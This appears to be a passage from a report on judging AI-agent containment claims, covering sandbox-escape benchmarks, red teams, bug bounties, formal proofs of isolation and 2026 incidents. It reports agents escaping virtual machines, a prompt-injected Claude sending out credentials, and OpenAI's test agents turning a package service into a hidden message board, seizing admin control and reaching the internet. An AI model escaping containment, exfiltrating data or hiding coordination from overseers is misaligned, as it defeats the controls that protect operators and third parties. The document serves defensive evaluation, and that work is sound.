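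The result is good evidence that Edera's design stops many escapes that depend on a shared kernel. It is much weaker evidence about Edera's main boundary, the hypervisor, because SandboxEscapeBench excludes hypervisor escapes. Edera also let Claude Opus 4.6 attack that boundary for several days, with access to the product's documentation, and the model did not get out. Edera says the boundary held "Not because the frontier model lacked capability", but one attempt by one model cannot establish that. By the formula above, a single run without an escape gives an upper bound of 95%, and Mythos Preview had already outperformed Opus 4.6 on the benchmark.

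A later test shows why the missing boundary matters. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes how a researcher at that security company asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from an ordinary virtual machine. The model escaped three times, even though the researcher updated the software between attempts, and the last time it used previously unreported faults. That machine ran on different virtualization software from Edera's, so the result does not refute Edera's claim. But SandboxEscapeBench relies on a virtual machine to hold any model that leaves the container, so testers of current models may need a stronger outer barrier.

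Testing well-configured products directly would be more useful to a buyer. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by Arnaud Fanthomme of the security company Escape, reports that agents escaped from misconfigured containers but never from hardened runc and gVisor containers. The escapes show that the agents were trying to get out and could use a way out when they found one, which makes the lack of escapes from the hardened containers more informative. The strength of this evidence for a claim about runc or gVisor still depends on the number of runs, the models and the token budgets.

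Before testing its real sandbox, any vendor could plant known faults in a copy and measure how often the same model finds them with the same budget. If the model misses most of them, its failure to escape the real sandbox is weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. Even a high success rate would probably overstate the model's ability to find unknown faults, because published faults are easier to find.

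Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. *AgentEscapeBench* is a step toward such comparisons. It has each model write an attack on a particular sandbox, such as Docker or Firecracker, then runs the attack in a fresh virtual machine to see whether it works. The results are arranged by model and sandbox, so a buyer can compare how different sandboxes fare against the same model.

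## Red teams and bug bounties

A benchmark such as SandboxEscapeBench measures how well a model exploits weaknesses the testers planted. A red team attacks a real system with its owner's permission and looks for weaknesses nobody planted. A bug bounty invites outsiders to do the same and pays them for what they find. Vendors cite both as evidence of containment, but the strength of that evidence depends largely on terms the vendor sets or agrees to before the attack starts.

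### Setting up an engagement

Suppose the vendor from the first section hires a red team to test its claim that the sales agent cannot read the database password. The testers succeed if they obtain the password, which would disprove the claim. A vaguer objective, such as assessing the platform's security, would leave room to argue about whether the claim had failed. The vendor can put a dummy password on the gateway so that nobody touches real data.

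The rules of engagement set out what the testers may attack and when they must stop. On a shared cloud service, they might have to stop as soon as they could open another customer's sandbox. Some rules also exclude routes a real attacker would use. If the vendor bars attacks on the software registry because another company runs it, a clean result does not cover transitive access through the registry.

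How much a test shows about a sandbox depends heavily on the access testers start with. Testers who start at a chat window first have to get the model to run hostile code, and if they spend all their time on that, they have hardly tested the sandbox. For a bounty in August 2026, Vercel assumed that the attacker already had administrator rights in the container and full access to the microVM's kernel. Testers need a starting point like this to check a claim that containment holds whatever the agent does.

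Giving a two-week red team the source code partly makes up for the months a real attacker may have. Withholding it makes little sense for an open-source product such as OpenShell, since attackers can already read the code. Time limits can also decide the result. Childs reports that at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2026, a researcher could not get an attack on OpenAI's coding agent Codex working "within the time allotted". The recorded failure does not show whether the attack would have worked with another day.

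After the vendor fixes what the testers found, the testers should repeat the attacks and try variations, because first fixes are often incomplete. For example, OpenAI rebuilt an internal package service after its agents had misused it. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates both the rebuilt service and the agents' renewed internet access through it to 8 July 2026.

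### Penetration tests, bank tests and open bounties

A penetration test usually looks for as many faults as possible in an agreed list of systems, while a red team pursues one objective by any route the rules allow. Companies use both terms loosely, so a buyer learns more from a report's scope than from its title.

Banks in the European Union use a stricter kind of test. In 2018, the European Central Bank published TIBER-EU, a framework for testing banks against realistic attacks. One team studies who is likely to attack the bank and how, and another imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the test also shows whether the bank's defenders notice the attack. If the attackers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so that they can test the inner defences even when the outer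 one holds. EU law now requires the most important financial firms to undergo tests of this kind, generally every three years.

| | Penetration test | Red team | TIBER-EU | Open bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find many faults in listed systems | Reach an agreed objective | Reach a bank's critical functions as its likely attackers would | Collect any fault that qualifies for payment |
| Usual length | Days or weeks | Weeks or months | At least 12 weeks of attack | Two weeks to permanent |
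| Do the defenders know? | Usually | Often not | Only the control team | Yes, in general |
| Is the effort known? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |

A company that runs AI agents could borrow the leg-up and the secrecy from TIBER-EU. A test of its live systems would cover its network policies and its staff's reactions, which a test of the vendor's product leaves out. But TIBER-EU tests are based on known attackers, and few organizations have much intelligence on how an AI agent would attack them from inside. Banks also keep the detailed results confidential, so outsiders cannot use them to judge a product.

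The last row of the table shows the main weakness of bounties as evidence. A company pays for successful attacks and usually has no record of failed ones, so a month without reports may mean that hundreds of experts tried and failed or that nobody tried. Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* praises bounties for year-round scrutiny by varied testers, but says some testers prefer large numbers of easy finds, which skews results toward less serious faults. The number of reports is also a poor measure of effort. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) says that GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private programme in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports.

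### What bounties on sandboxes have found

Google's kvmCTF bounty covers KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) explains that contestants book time on a virtual machine that runs alone on a physical server and try to attack the host. They have to use a previously unknown fault. A full escape earns $250,000, writing to any part of the host's memory earns $100,000, reading any part of it earns $50,000, and a crash earns $20,000. The smaller rewards give researchers a reason to report partial successes, which would earn nothing under an all-or-nothing prize.

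In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* reported that Google had paid its top reward for a fault called Januscape. The fault affected machines with AMD or Intel processors and had gone unnoticed for 16 years, which is most of the time since KVM was added to Linux in 2007, according to Dark Reading's *Google Opens $250K Bug Bounty Contest for VM Hypervisor*. It was therefore already present when kvmCTF opened in June 2024, and the $250,000 reward did not bring it to light at once.

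Januscape threatens some KVM hosts more than others. In Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*, Hyunwoo Kim, who found the flaw, says it threatens hosts that accept untrusted customers and let them run virtual machines inside their own. An auditor can check whether a sandbox provider allows these nested virtual machines.

kvmCTF's scope is also narrower than the phrase "virtual machine escape" suggests, because the fault has to be in KVM. PwnEscape was in the host kernel's networking code, so by Google's 2024 rules it would apparently not have qualified. A vendor whose sandbox uses KVM can cite kvmCTF as evidence about that one component, but not about the sandbox as a whole.

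PwnEscape came out of Vercel's bounty, which covered a whole product. For two weeks from 18 August 2026, Vercel offered up to $50,000 per report from a pool of $1 million. It paid for escapes from the microVM and for leaks through its firewall that left the microVM intact. It excluded escapes from the inner container that reached only the microVM's own kernel, because it does not rely on that container for security. This exclusion is fair because it follows from Vercel's claims. Vercel also required a live demonstration, which keeps out speculative reports but misses suspected faults that nobody had time to exploit.

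Before the bounty, Vercel's chief technology officer had set an openly available AI model without safeguards to attack the same sandbox. The model studied the microVM's kernel and built its own testing tools, but did not escape. The Hacker News reports that PwnEscape's finders later said they had seen no misconfiguration and that the sandbox was hardened beyond normal industry standards. The first test had found no problem in a well-built product that still depended on a critically flawed kernel.

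The bounty did not eliminate every flaw either. In October the security company AIR announced another way to leak data from Vercel's sandbox, through a server that the sandbox was allowed to contact. According to *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026), the flaw appeared to be longstanding, and AIR said Vercel did not yet know how to fix it. The bounty covered leaks of this kind, so either its participants missed this one or their reports had not led to a fix.

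Pydantic, a software company, ran a much smaller bounty on Monty, its sandbox for code written by AI. Attackers broke it within 48 hours in April 2026. The company then fixed the faults, re-audited the code and opened a second round with the reward doubled to $10,000, according to Plushcap's *Hack Monty 2*. The second round is a public retest, which few vendors offer. But if no one reports a bypass, that is weaker evidence of security than it would be with a $250,000 reward, because skilled researchers can earn more on other targets.

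### Attempts and adaptation

Red teams also test whether someone can turn an agent against its own user. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic ran a controlled exercise in which an employee received what looked like a colleague's request to run a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt read like routine work, but one step sent stored credentials outside the company. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 repetitions.

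Anthropic's model-level defences depend on what the user appears to want, and here the user had supplied the instructions. The company concluded that only limits in the agent's environment would have worked: a network rule blocking the transfer and file restrictions that kept the agent from reading the credentials. The reasoning is convincing, but repeating the 25 runs with both limits switched on would have tested it. The conclusion also matters to customers because Claude Code's default settings provide neither limit.

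The result applies to one prompt, delivered in one way. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark of prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions for an agent to follow, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. An adaptive attacker uses the outcome of each attempt to change the next.

A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure as 99.9% protection, but an attacker with an afternoon to spend would care about the second, which is at least 50 times higher. A success rate reported without the number of attempts is therefore close to meaningless.

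It is less clear how much of the increase comes from adaptation. If every attempt had an independent 0.1% chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 9.5% of the time:

> 1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

The published figure is lower than this, possibly because some of the benchmark's targets are much harder than others and repeated attempts succeed mainly on the easy ones. Rounding also matters, because a true rate of 0.05% per attempt would give about 4.9% after 100 attempts. Repetition alone could explain the increase, so a tester who wants to measure the effect of adaptation has to run 100 fixed attempts as well as 100 adaptive ones.

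Adaptation matters more when testing a firewall or gateway than when testing a language model. A model may refuse a request once and obey it the next time, so repetition alone can work. A network rule normally handles the same request the same way, so sending a forbidden request 10,000 times provides little more evidence than sending it once. To learn more, a tester has to change the request or the route. When a vendor reports thousands of blocked attempts against a gateway, a buyer should ask how many were really different.

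### How scope can protect a claim

A valid finding can leave a vendor's claim officially unchanged because the vendor decides which findings count. A dispute of this kind arose in May 2026 over NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed environment for an agent called OpenClaw. The security company Lasso showed that a malicious software package could lead the agent to send out a file of access keys, and that planted text could make it rewrite its own persistent instructions. NVIDIA replied that these attacks were outside its bounty because the sandbox had behaved as configured, according to TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration*.

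NVIDIA has a reasonable case. A bounty pays for defects that the vendor can repair. If an operator lets an agent contact a site, no patch to the sandbox can separate the uploads the operator would have wanted from the rest. NVIDIA could end up paying for the same observation about every customer's settings, and it already warns of leaks like this in its security guide. Lasso researcher Noy Pearl also acknowledged that NVIDIA was unusual in shipping a sandbox at all.

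Pearl objected that "behaved as configured" suits an ordinary program with predictable behaviour, whereas any text an agent reads can redirect it. Operators therefore have good reason to expect manipulation, but a permitted upload is still not a sandbox fault.

The stronger objection is that NVIDIA had advertised that OpenShell, which NemoClaw uses, would stop even a compromised agent from leaking credentials. Lasso's finding is consistent with the narrower claim that OpenShell enforces the operator's policy, but it contradicts this broader promise, so NVIDIA cannot defend both the promise and the bounty's scope.

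Anthropic handled the leak from Cowork through an approved address differently. It acknowledged that the sandbox had worked as built, but still treated the leak as a risk it had missed and changed the product. That was easier for Anthropic because it ran the service at that address. Any vendor can at least publish the findings it rejected as out of scope, so that buyers can compare them with its promises.

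### Continuous testing by AI agents

A yearly test examines one version of a product that may change every week. If a faulty update can arrive on any day, yearly testing leaves it undiscovered for six months on average. A nightly test would catch it within half a day on average, if it can detect that kind of fault.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI included continuous security testing among the controls in its 18 August update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI wrote later that month that safeguards have to work "at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also warns that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents. A small human team working office hours does not resemble such a group.

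By October OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack its own training environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks meant to be isolated. OpenAI made these serious findings itself before resuming its most advanced training, and they are the best public argument for automated red teams.

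Automated testing has its own risks. A model strong enough to test a boundary well can do damage if it gets through, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, so the test environment needs a stronger outer boundary and no real credentials. A model may also give up early, as GPT-5.2 did in SandboxEscapeBench. If this happens in every nightly test, the clean results are not evidence that the boundary holds. Testers can detect this problem by occasionally planting a known fault and checking whether the model finds it.

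More findings also help only if someone understands them. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who responded to the package service's failure in July did not see the significance of that finding.

People are still better at questioning the test itself, for example by asking whether its scope leaves out an important route or whether the vendor's claim is the one customers care about. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that outside researchers had found gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. A sensible arrangement is to run automated attacks after every change and have independent people test both the product and the automated attacks at least once a year. A vendor that can afford only one should choose according to how often its product changes, so a gateway updated weekly needs the automated tests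 more.

### What a clean report shows

A clean report shows that particular testers, with particular access and time, did not reach the objective on one version of the system. That can be strong evidence if they were capable and tried hard. A report shows little unless it includes:

- the exact claim under test, with the configuration and builds
- who the testers were, who paid them, and which AI models and tools they used
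- their starting access, whether they had the source code, and any help they received along the way
- hours of work and computing budget, since calendar dates can hide a part-time effort
- the number of attempts, how many were really different, and whether the testers adapted
- the routes they tried and the routes the rules put off limits
- every finding, including crashes, unproven suspicions and anything the vendor rejected as out of scope
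- whether defenders knew about the test or interfered with it
- the fixes, and the result of the retest on a named build

For the sales agent, a useful summary might read:

> Three testers spent 60 working days trying to read a dummy database password from the gateway. They had the source code and administrator rights inside the sandbox, and they changed their approach after each failure. They did not attack the software registry. They found two faults, one of which exposed the password. The vendor fixed both. The testers then spent five more days on the attached builds and could not reproduce either fault or find a variation that worked.

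This summary reports a successful attack, but it gives a buyer more reason for confidence than a bare statement that testers found no way out. Vendors sometimes refuse to release a red-team report because it would help attackers. That can justify withholding the details of an unfixed fault, but an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing how many days the testers worked or whether they had the source code.

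## Mathematical proofs of isolation and network policy

A red team can try only some of the routes out of a sandbox, but a mathematical proof can rule out every route within its scope, including routes no tester would think of. Cloud companies now publish proofs about several components that can help contain AI agents, so an auditor who reads "proven" in a vendor's documents has to work out exactly what was proved.

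A formal proof starts with a model, a mathematical description of how a system behaves. Researchers state a property, such as "no program can read another program's memory without permission", and derive it from the model step by step. Software checks every step against the rules of logic, so an error in the reasoning is very unlikely to go unnoticed. The result holds for every state and input in the model if the proof's assumptions are true.

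### Kernels

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to a few basic functions. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a proof of functional correctness, which means that the C code behaves exactly as a written specification describes. A specification could itself let one program spy on another, so they also proved that this one protects integrity (no program can change data without authorization) and confidentiality (no program can learn data without authorization). On some processors they also proved that the machine code matches the C code, so users need not trust the compiler.

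This verification took ten person-years for 9,000 lines of code, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2021) in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. Most of the agent sandboxes described so far depend on Linux, which together with KVM has over two million lines. At the same rate, verifying that code would take more than 2,000 person-years.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers take on trust. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the hardware. They also assume that devices with direct access to memory, such as network cards, do not overwrite the kernel. The original confidentiality proof was stricter. According to NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the project began, operators had to disable direct memory access and device interrupts, which would cripple an ordinary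 cloud server.

Some versions of seL4 also lack some of the proofs. The multicore version, for example, is unverified. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64* records that on 64-bit Arm, a common design for server processors, the confidentiality proof came after the proofs of correctness and integrity. An auditor therefore has to check that the proofs cover the processor and settings in use.

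### Hypervisors

Verifying a small part of a large system takes far less work than verifying the whole, and may be enough if that part alone enforces the property. To build SeKVM, Li and colleagues split KVM into a small core that controls all access to the virtual machines' data and a much larger remainder that includes the host's Linux kernel. They then proved that the core protects that data even if an attacker controls the remainder.

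SeKVM's design would have limited the damage from a fault like PwnEscape, which was in the host kernel's networking code. SeKVM treats that code as untrusted, so taking it over should not expose another customer's virtual machine. An attacker could still crash the host or read a password stored on the host itself, because the proof covers neither.

AWS applied the same idea to a commercial service. Its Nitro hypervisor had previously handled isolation along with device drivers and business logic. AWS moved the isolation work into a new component underneath, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and the rest of the hypervisor must now go through that component to access a virtual machine's data. AWS released it in June 2026 on servers with its Graviton5 processor, according to InfoQ (2026).

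To prove that secrets do not leak, both teams used a property called noninterference. If two states of a system look the same to an observer before a step, they must still look the same afterwards. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates this with two machines that each hold one public and one private number. The observer sees only the public numbers, which start out equal. A program that changes the public number depending on the private one violates noninterference, because the two machines may then look different and the observer can deduce something about the private numbers.

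For Firecracker, the microVM monitor, AWS uses a lighter method called bounded model checking. A tool called Kani examines every possible input, up to fixed limits, to selected pieces of Firecracker's code. It does not check the isolation of the microVM as a whole.

| | SeKVM | Nitro Isolation Engine | Firecracker's Kani checks (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data | The same, plus correct behaviour and freedom from memory errors | Selected properties, such as limits on disk and network use |
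| Size or cost | 3,800 lines of code, two person-years | 330,000 lines of models and proofs | 27 checks, which take about 15 minutes on every code change |
| Main assumptions and exclusions | Trusts the compiler and the hardware model; excludes side channels | Trusts the Rust compiler and the hardware; some operations still unproved | Excludes inputs beyond the limits, the rest of Firecracker, and KVM |

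Even the smallest of these efforts found bugs. Kani (2023) reports five in the code that limits each microVM's use of the disk and network, and one in the code that passes data between a microVM and the host. One rounding error let a microVM exceed its limit by up to 0.01%. Firecracker's developers had earlier written a proof by hand that implied this could not happen, but they had treated −⌊−x⌋ as ⌊x⌋, which is x rounded down, when it equals x rounded up. Nobody noticed the mistake until Kani's check of the property failed.

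InfoQ writes that the Nitro Isolation Engine provides "mathematically proven isolation between virtual machines". That is accurate for the operations the proof covers, which Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, says are those that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, add that the proof covers only some of the handling of memory faults and other aborts, and does not yet cover PCI device management or virtual interrupt handling. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, which would let them confirm what the proof covers.

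The proof covers isolation between AWS virtual machines, which may not be the boundary a buyer cares about. If a vendor runs several customers' agents in containers inside one virtual machine, the proof does not show that those agents are isolated from each other.

The two hypervisor proofs also don't rule out an agent giving away its own data. Virtual machines have to communicate, so both proofs allow a virtual machine to release information on purpose. Li and colleagues also exclude the case where a compromised virtual machine reveals its own secrets. An agent could therefore follow planted instructions and upload its user's files without violating either proof's guarantees.

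### Cloud permissions and networks

An agent's cloud account may give it access to storage, databases and other services that no hypervisor controls. AWS customers write policies that specify who may do what, and AWS checks them with a tool called Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) explains that Zelkova determines whether one policy allows any request that another would refuse.

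In one example, a policy lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. A second policy lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Zelkova turns both policies into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. The solver shows that the second policy allows everything the first one does. It also finds requests that only the second policy allows, such as a stranger reading the answers. Someone who tested the second policy only with students' accounts would have missed this.

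Zelkova answers 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds, and AWS runs it many millions of times a day. Its answers depend on the policies it receives, a correct model of how AWS interprets them, and the definition of the property being checked. *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains that AWS counts a policy as "public" if, among other conditions, it allows access from more than a certain number of internet addresses. A policy that admits one attacker's address could fall below that threshold, so Zelkova could correctly return "not public" while the data is still exposed.

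A vendor that claims a policy never allows something needs a method that covers every request, which pattern matching does not. *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk on Zelkova, builds a simplified version of the tool and concludes that its formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary" for cloud permissions. That may be true for everyday mistakes, which simpler checks often catch.

Tiros, another AWS tool, translates a customer's network settings into logical formulas and determines whether one machine could reach another, without sending any traffic. Microsoft's SecGuru compares network policies, and represents addresses as strings of binary digits so that a solver can check them all together. Both tools' results hold only if the settings analyzed are the ones in force and the network equipment implements them correctly.

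### Direct connections and indirect paths

The choice of property matters even in a very small network. Suppose an agent runs in a network with three other parts: a package mirror, which is a server that supplies copies of public software packages; an internal service, such as a reporting tool; and the internet. The operator has set up these connections:

| From | Can contact |
|---|---|
| Agent | Package mirror, internal service |
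| Internal service | Package mirror |
| Package mirror | Internet |

The operator's rule is that the agent must have no direct connection to the internet. The first row shows that the rule holds, and a solver would prove it instantly. But the agent can contact the mirror and the mirror can contact the internet, so the agent has an indirect path to the internet.

To find every such path, start with the agent alone and keep adding whatever the parts found so far can contact:

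> Start: {agent}
> After one step: {agent, package mirror, internal service}
> After two steps: {agent, package mirror, internal service, internet}

The internet is in the final set, so the statement "no path leads from the agent to the internet" is false. Let E be the set of direct connections and E⁺ the set of all pairs joined by one or more connections in a row. The operator checked that (agent, internet) is not in E, but should have checked that it is not in E⁺. The second condition implies the first, because every direct connection is also a path.

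If the operator blocks the connection from the agent to the mirror, the agent can still reach the internet through the internal service and then the mirror. Removing the mirror's internet connection closes both paths, because it is the only connection to the internet. The operator could then load new packages onto the mirror by hand.

A path on such a graph shows only a possible route. If the mirror downloads a fixed list of packages every night and ignores what the agent sends, the agent may be unable to send anything out through it, but the operator would have to prove or test that the mirror behaves this way. The absence of any path is much stronger evidence, as long as the graph includes every connection, so that is the property to check for containment. In 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package service even though the network blocked direct connections.

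### Agent policy

AWS's AgentCore gateway uses policies written in Cedar, a language that leaves out loops and other features that would make policies hard to analyse. Cedar's developers maintain two versions of the engine that decides whether to allow a request. Customers run the faster version, which is written in Rust. The other is a model in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The developers have proved, for example, that this model refuses any request that no policy permits, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it.

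The proofs apply to the Lean model, so the developers also need evidence that the Rust code gives the same answers. They use differential testing, in which they generate huge numbers of random policies and requests, run both versions and investigate any disagreement. In 2024 they reported that writing the proofs had exposed four bugs, and that differential testing and other randomized tests had found 21 more. A model with proofs is evidently useful even as a standard to test against, but the evidence that the code matches the model still comes from testing.

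Dobrin and Chmiel's *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* tries to prove properties of the code itself. Their product is a separate program that approves or refuses an agent's actions. The property they care about most is that it fails closed, meaning it refuses an action when something goes wrong.

Dobrin and Chmiel provide two proofs. The first uses an SMT solver on a model of the checkpoint. It shows that, in every state where the system has its fail-closed setting, an action gets through only if the kernel allowed it and no communication error occurred. The second uses Kani on a function in the production code that the shipped product calls directly, so there is no separate model that could come to differ from the code.

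The second proof covers only the function that controls a circuit breaker, which stops the agent's software from sending requests for a while after the kernel has failed. The function does not decide whether an action complies with the operator's policy. The circuit breaker has three states, and the function also takes two yes-or-no inputs, so there are only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. Dobrin and Chmiel also run an ordinary test of all 12, which covers every input just as the proof does.

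They acknowledge that they have tested the policy evaluation, approval signing and logs but not proved them correct, and that no outside red team has attacked a live deployment. They also write that the proof settles whether the kernel fails closed under heavy load. But the proof assumes that the circuit breaker has correct information about the kernel, and they leave open whether heavy load could make that information outdated.

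Their broader evidence comes from testing. In one experiment, a program designed to escape tried 704 times to change the protected core of the system the kernel governed. The kernel blocked every attempt and allowed 296 harmless changes. This result depends on their stated but untested assumption that the attacker cannot read the operator's signing key.

### How a proof can be right and the claim wrong

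A proof can establish the wrong property. seL4's developers warn that a proof establishes what you stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". Li and colleagues found that most of the bugs in their first version of SeKVM arose because the code correctly implemented an insecure specification. They also describe a hypothetical fault in which the hypervisor briefly gives one virtual machine access to another's memory, then corrects the mistake. Some earlier methods would miss it because they compare only the final result, although a second processor could have read the memory before the correction.

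Agent policies have the same problem. AWS lets administrators describe a policy in ordinary language, has a language model translate it into Cedar, and then analyses the result. The analysis catches contradictions. AWS's post on choosing Cedar gives the example of a policy that requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", which would never allow anything. But if an administrator asked for a refund limit of $100 and the model wrote $1,000, the policy would contain no contradiction, and someone would have to compare it with what the administrator wanted to find the error.

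A model of a network can also leave out a service. Code in AgentCore's Sandbox mode could send data out through DNS lookups. A graph that omitted the DNS server would have shown no path to the internet, so a proof of isolation could have been valid for the graph but wrong about the actual network. Auditors should ask how the vendor built its list of services and whether anyone has compared that list with traffic on the running network.

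The code may differ from the model, or change after someone has checked it. Dobrin and Chmiel moved their kernel from Python to Rust, compared the two versions on 1,000 test cases, and got identical results. Once the Rust version was in use, the first daily comparison on the live system found nine differences that an earlier, sampled check had missed.

Firecracker's vulnerability of April 2026 also lay outside what the 2023 checks covered. AWS explains that the fault was in a way of connecting virtual devices that operators have to turn on, and that it involved changing a data queue's settings while the device was running. The 2023 check of these queues allowed the microVM's memory to contain anything, but kept the queue's size and location fixed because the calculation would otherwise have become too large. A vendor could therefore have truthfully said in early 2026 that Firecracker's developers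 used formal verification on its device code, even though that code contained this fault.

Timing leaks are harder to rule out. Two programs on one processor share caches, which hold recently used data, so one program can affect how fast the other runs. A program that controls this effect can signal secrets across a boundary that is closed according to the proof. Sison (2026) reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that researchers are still working on a proof that seL4 prevents such leaks. The proof needs hardware that can clear or divide all of this shared state. Most modern processors can't do this, though an experimental one that Sison's group developed with ETH Zürich can. AWS writes in *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* that it instead designs its systems to limit how much hardware customers share.

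Finally, an action may never reach the verified component. Cedar's proofs do not cover requests that bypass AWS's gateway. If an agent can open its own connections, the network proof matters more than the policy proof because it would show whether another route exists.

### What stating the assumptions achieves

Formal-methods researchers reasonably reply to these objections that all software depends on assumptions about its hardware, its compiler and how people use it, and that most vendors never write them down. Writing a proof forces researchers to state most of these assumptions. seL4's developers argue that, with a complete list, someone deciding whether to trust a system can examine a few small, specific items instead of reading many thousands of lines of code.

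seL4's developers report no functional correctness defects in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years since 2009. Over the same period, they found small defects in every category of unverified code, including the startup code and the assumptions about hardware. The developers have an interest in this result, and far fewer people have attacked seL4 than Linux. But the verified and unverified code belong to the same project, with the same engineers and users, so popularity does not explain why the defects were all in the unverified parts.

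The list can still be incomplete. seL4's developers single out virtual memory, the hardware mechanism that separates programs' memory, because they had to work out the necessary conditions themselves and no software checked that they had found them all. Another gap, according to Sison, is that nobody has yet proved all the kernel behaviour that seL4's manual leads developers to expect.

Proofs therefore change what testers should work on. seL4's developers still run hundreds of tests on every code change, aimed at hardware interfaces, unverified versions, and whether the specification describes what they intended. An auditor can use a vendor's list of assumptions in the same way. For the sales agent's network, a claim that makes this possible might read:

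> In the attached model, no path leads from the sandbox to the internet. The model includes every service the sandbox can contact, everything those services can contact in turn, and the name server. The result depends on the network plugin enforcing the attached policies. The vendor compared the model with the live configuration on 1 December 2026 and repeats the comparison after every change.

An auditor who doubts this claim can look for a missing service or test the plugin instead of attacking the network at random.

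### What automation and AI have changed about cost

Until recently, the work of writing proofs kept them out of most products. The volunteers and companies verifying Rust's standard library, a collection of code that most Rust programs use, wrote almost everything by hand in the first year. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports 725 hand-written Kani checks and more than 50 proofs with another tool. The project then built a program that generates checks automatically. The program produced 16,748 checks, of which 11,970 passed, according to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*.

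Those automatic checks take very little human effort, but they look for general faults such as memory errors, which are the same for every program. Checking that a function does its particular job requires someone to specify that job. Such specifications remained scarce, and the project verified only 989 functions against them, counting both the automatic and the hand-written work.

AI models can now write machine-checked proofs, so the person-years that seL4 and SeKVM took are no longer a good guide to how much work a similar proof would need. Proof writing suits AI because the checker rejects faulty proofs and the model can try again. An auditor only needs to run a reliable checker and confirm that nobody added an extra assumption, and does not have to trust the model or read its proof.

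A proof checker will accept a correct proof even if the property it proves is useless. *Kani*, a paper on the model checker of the same name, describes a case study in which an AI coding assistant helped draft the specifications for a time-management library. This saves effort, but if one model writes the code, the specification and the proof, all three can contain the same misunderstanding. A vendor might easily prove that its agent has no direct connection to the internet, but overlook an indirect connection through a package mirror.

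Buyers should therefore expect to see more proofs, and should not judge a proof's value by its length or difficulty. The statement of what a vendor proved, including its assumptions, is often short enough to read in full. Someone who understands the deployment should read it and compare it with the vendor's claim.

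## Containment failures in running AI systems

In the summer of 2026, several AI laboratories and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents had attacked real people or organizations over the internet during tests. Each case shows which control people had relied on, how someone noticed the problem, and what changed afterwards.

### OpenAI's package service

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the models without the filters that normally block such work, to measure their full ability. Containment therefore depended on the test environment. Each run had its own container, and network rules blocked direct connections to the internet.

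The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal package service, its own installation of JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched packages from public registries. No container had to connect to a registry itself, which reduced outside contact. But the service could reach the internet, which gave the agents an indirect path out.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the misuse of this service back to the spring. On 12 May, an agent left a note in it asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had a shared message board. They didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the login OpenAI had given them let them write files. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the service and reached the internet.

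On 27 June a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 4 July heavy traffic from the agents took the service down, and responders discovered that agents had administrator control of it. Responders took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the functions the agents had exploited.

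This repair left the indirect path in place. According to the technical report, the rebuilt service came online on 6 July, although OpenAI's shorter account lists the rebuild under 8 July. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, but this did not prove that the path was closed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July an agent reached an outside website through the service.

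### The attack on Hugging Face

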